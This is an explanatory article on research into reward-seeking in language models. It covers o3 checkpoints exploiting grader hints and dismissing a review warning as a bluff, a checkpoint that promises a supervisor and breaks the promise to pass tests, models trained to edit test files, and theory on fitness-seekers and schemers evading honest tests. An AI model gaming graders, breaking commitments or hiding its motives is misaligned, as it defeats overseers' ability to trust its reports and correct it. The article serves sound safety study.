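The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either an early one or the released o3, under every wording of the instructions. It did not follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply following any hint it was given. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, and after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. In some of the cases with the warning,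 it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

These results are hard to interpret because the hint is part of the prompt. The model might read the hint as a correction to the request, or as part of a test in which the experimenters want to see the hint exploited. A better experiment would change what the model believes about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

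Højmark and colleagues of Apollo Research and OpenAI designed such an experiment. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and seeing how much the model's behaviour changes, rather than relying on what the model writes. On their tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of samples but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

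They change the belief with synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the claim as fact. One claim is that OpenAI's automatic graders give Python code a higher score if it builds lists with list comprehensions, a compact syntax, rather than explicit loops. The model under test then learns to predict these documents, much as it learned to predict text in its original training. The documents describe what the graders reward but never show an AI acting on it, because a model trained on such examples could simply imitate them.

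Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show why its behavior changes. If a model starts to use comprehensions after learning that graders like them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

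They therefore give the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and train a second copy of the model on the reverse. If $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, then the measure, as they give it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

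If 90% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows the other authority and zero for one that ignores both. When averaging over several features, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds, $\ln\frac{\text{rate}}{1-\text{rate}}$, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

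They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. The features were three harmless choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination.

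The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests rose from the early to the late checkpoints, no matter which authority opposed the grader. The gaps changed much less when two other authorities opposed each other, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but smaller and less consistent on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

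### The broken promise

In the promise test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish the task. For this test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts. The log-odds gaps follow from the two rates.

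| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The rate of broken promises fell to 9% in the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty, even though that copy had also learned that OpenAI's leadership prefers completion. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Log Falsification showed the same pattern, with a small difference between the two copies of the early checkpoint and a large one between those of the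 late checkpoint.

Some of the written reasoning makes the choice explicit. In one sample, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise, and decided to make the promise and break it.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on programming tasks and rewarded them only for passing unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. A model can hack rewards like this without seeking reward, since it could skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

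Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks. For comprehensions, the mean gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The synthetic documents did not mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than a trick for passing tests. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected this model less.

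### How far the measurement can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's existing bias and to weak training of that version, and more varied training data reduced this preference.

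Documents about one authority may be more convincing than documents about another, which would bias the size of a gap. This cannot easily explain why the gap grows between checkpoints finetuned on the same documents. Later checkpoints might learn more from the documents or reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues tested such explanations and found none sufficient. Chance also seems unlikely to explain the largest gaps, although each result comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rates ranged only from 82% to 86%.

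A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned the documents and still fail to recall them during a complex task. The finetuning could also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not check. Future models might recognise the false beliefs as implanted and hide how they would otherwise act. The evidence for a trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. It does not measure how strongly the released o3, or any later model, seeks reward.

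### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay by one of the researchers who studied o3, uses a toy model to ask when training should produce reward-seeking. The model divides training attempts into those in which the AI reasons about reward and acts on it, and those in which it does not. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI makes a reward-seeking attempt, and $s$ is the expected reward in such an attempt. The local skill $\ell$ is the expected reward in other attempts, where the AI relies on what it has learned to do in that environment.

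All three quantities change during training. The essay makes each one a logistic function of an underlying number, which is its log-odds. Gradient ascent on $R$ then changes the three log-odds at the rates

$$\dot z_p = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \dot z_s = \alpha_s\, p\, s(1-s), \qquad \dot z_\ell = \alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_\ell$ determine how easily the AI can learn each skill. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative, and each skill improves faster the more often the AI uses it.

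Suppose reward-seeking is rare but works better at first, with $p = 0.01$, $s = 0.6$, $\ell = 0.4$ and both constants equal to 1. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of about 0.002, and those of the local skill rise at about 0.24, which is 120 times as fast. The local skill therefore catches up, and reward-seeking loses its advantage, while $p$ is still about 1%.

Now suppose the AI trains on 240 such environments at once. Reasoning about the grader is useful in all of them, so each update to $p$ or $s$ in one environment also carries over to every other at half strength, while local skills do not carry over. If these effects add up, $p$ and $s$ change $1 + 239 \times 0.5 \approx 120$ times as fast as before. The AI then comes to use reward-seeking in most attempts before its local skill reaches 0.7.

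In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win out. This also held when the environments differed. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also uses a toy model to illustrate how the strategies a model tries early can determine what it learns.

Turner had already allowed in *Reward is not the optimization target* that very varied tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward. The toy model makes this possibility precise, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers between environments at least as well as the alternatives. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. If careful reading of instructions transfers equally well and earns as much reward, there is no reason to expect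 varied training to favour reward-seeking. The essay also assumes that skill at the task itself does not help a reward-seeking attempt, an assumption it calls "probably pretty unrealistic". It proposes tests on small language models, in which researchers could set the initial advantage of reward-seeking and measure how well reward-seeking transfers.

### Exploiting a specification and valuing reward

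When language models became known for cheating on programming tests, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. Turner replied in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, an AI produces output that scores well in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test answers into its program. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes the reward. Turner argues that almost all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming, whereas the 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

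Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper with reward, but it does not show whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they bring reward. Turner grants that researchers cannot yet test this reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward for its own sake or want it for some other purpose. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI.

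Some cases are hard to classify as either reward tampering or specification gaming. A reader mentioned a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer only supplies an input to that function.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. His earlier argument assumed that an agent would form its goals before it knew what reward was. But a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. The model may also have read that clever AIs pursue reward, and start to act that way. Turner also thinks developers could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to put reward first.

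Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and gives criteria for when this prediction has failed. After standard training, a system would have to choose reward over the task in more than 70% of cases, across varied contexts, and also try to influence the reward signal. To count as spontaneous, this behaviour would have to come from reinforcement learning and not from text the model was trained on. Reproducing the behaviour in a model never trained on text about AI would be one way to show this.

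The o3 results do not meet these criteria. The late checkpoint broke its promise to finish its task. It gave up the task for the expected reward when it answered 4 to a request for an odd number, but it did not try to change how the grader worked. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition of reward-seeking, so their findings can be correct without refuting Turner's prediction.

Readers of Turner's reply disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought that models like o3 want to solve "the task", understood more as what earns reward than as what people intend, and that this could become dangerous for reasons similar to those for valuing reward itself. Another asked what developers should do differently, and one answer was that protecting the reward function from tampering matters much more if an AI values the reward signal itself.

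### Reward as an end or as a means

A terminal reward-seeker has the grader's approval as its final goal. An instrumental one seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding training that would change that goal. Both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as approval serves their goals, so the contrastive experiment cannot distinguish them. A third possibility is a model that aims to serve its developers and treats the grader as the best evidence of what they want, even when documents about their leadership suggest they want something else.

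Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that terminal reward-seeking is only one member of a wider class. A fitness-seeker pursues whatever makes training or selection keep it, or something closely tied to that. Mallen describes several idealised kinds:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward in the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants its current action to receive as much credit as possible, so it counts only the discounted rewards that follow that action.
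- A deployment influence seeker wants to be the model that people end up using, even if it has to give up reward now.

Language models are typically given a single reward at the end of an episode. The first two goals then lead to the same behaviour, so training may produce either one. Mallen distinguishes models with any of these goals from schemers, which seek influence to serve a further long-term goal. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to connect good performance with that goal. If training never requires this step, the step may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

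Mallen proposes an "honest test" to distinguish some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process in an isolated system, then observe whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, even though the developers may then not deploy it. An influence seeker or a schemer should refuse, so as to hide its motives. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

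Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether the hint experiment already works like an honest test. One argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious violation, so the late checkpoint is probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that being caught would have bad consequences. It also often reasoned its way to the conclusion that nobody would catch it or that the experimenters intended it to use the hint. On this view, researchers cannot yet tell whether it sought reward as an end in itself or as a means to another goal.

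The answer affects how a model will behave when nobody is grading it. A fitness-seeker might always act as if it could be in training, and so keep behaving as its graders would want. Or it might give more weight to its other motives once it is confident that training is over, which could make its behaviour better or worse depending on those motives. Mallen also warns against training away every visible sign of reward-seeking. A reward-seeker might only learn to distrust honest tests, and repeatedly selecting against models that fail them could favour influence seekers and schemers, which have a reason to pass. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some high-quality checks out of training, but competitive pressure may lead them to train against those checks too.
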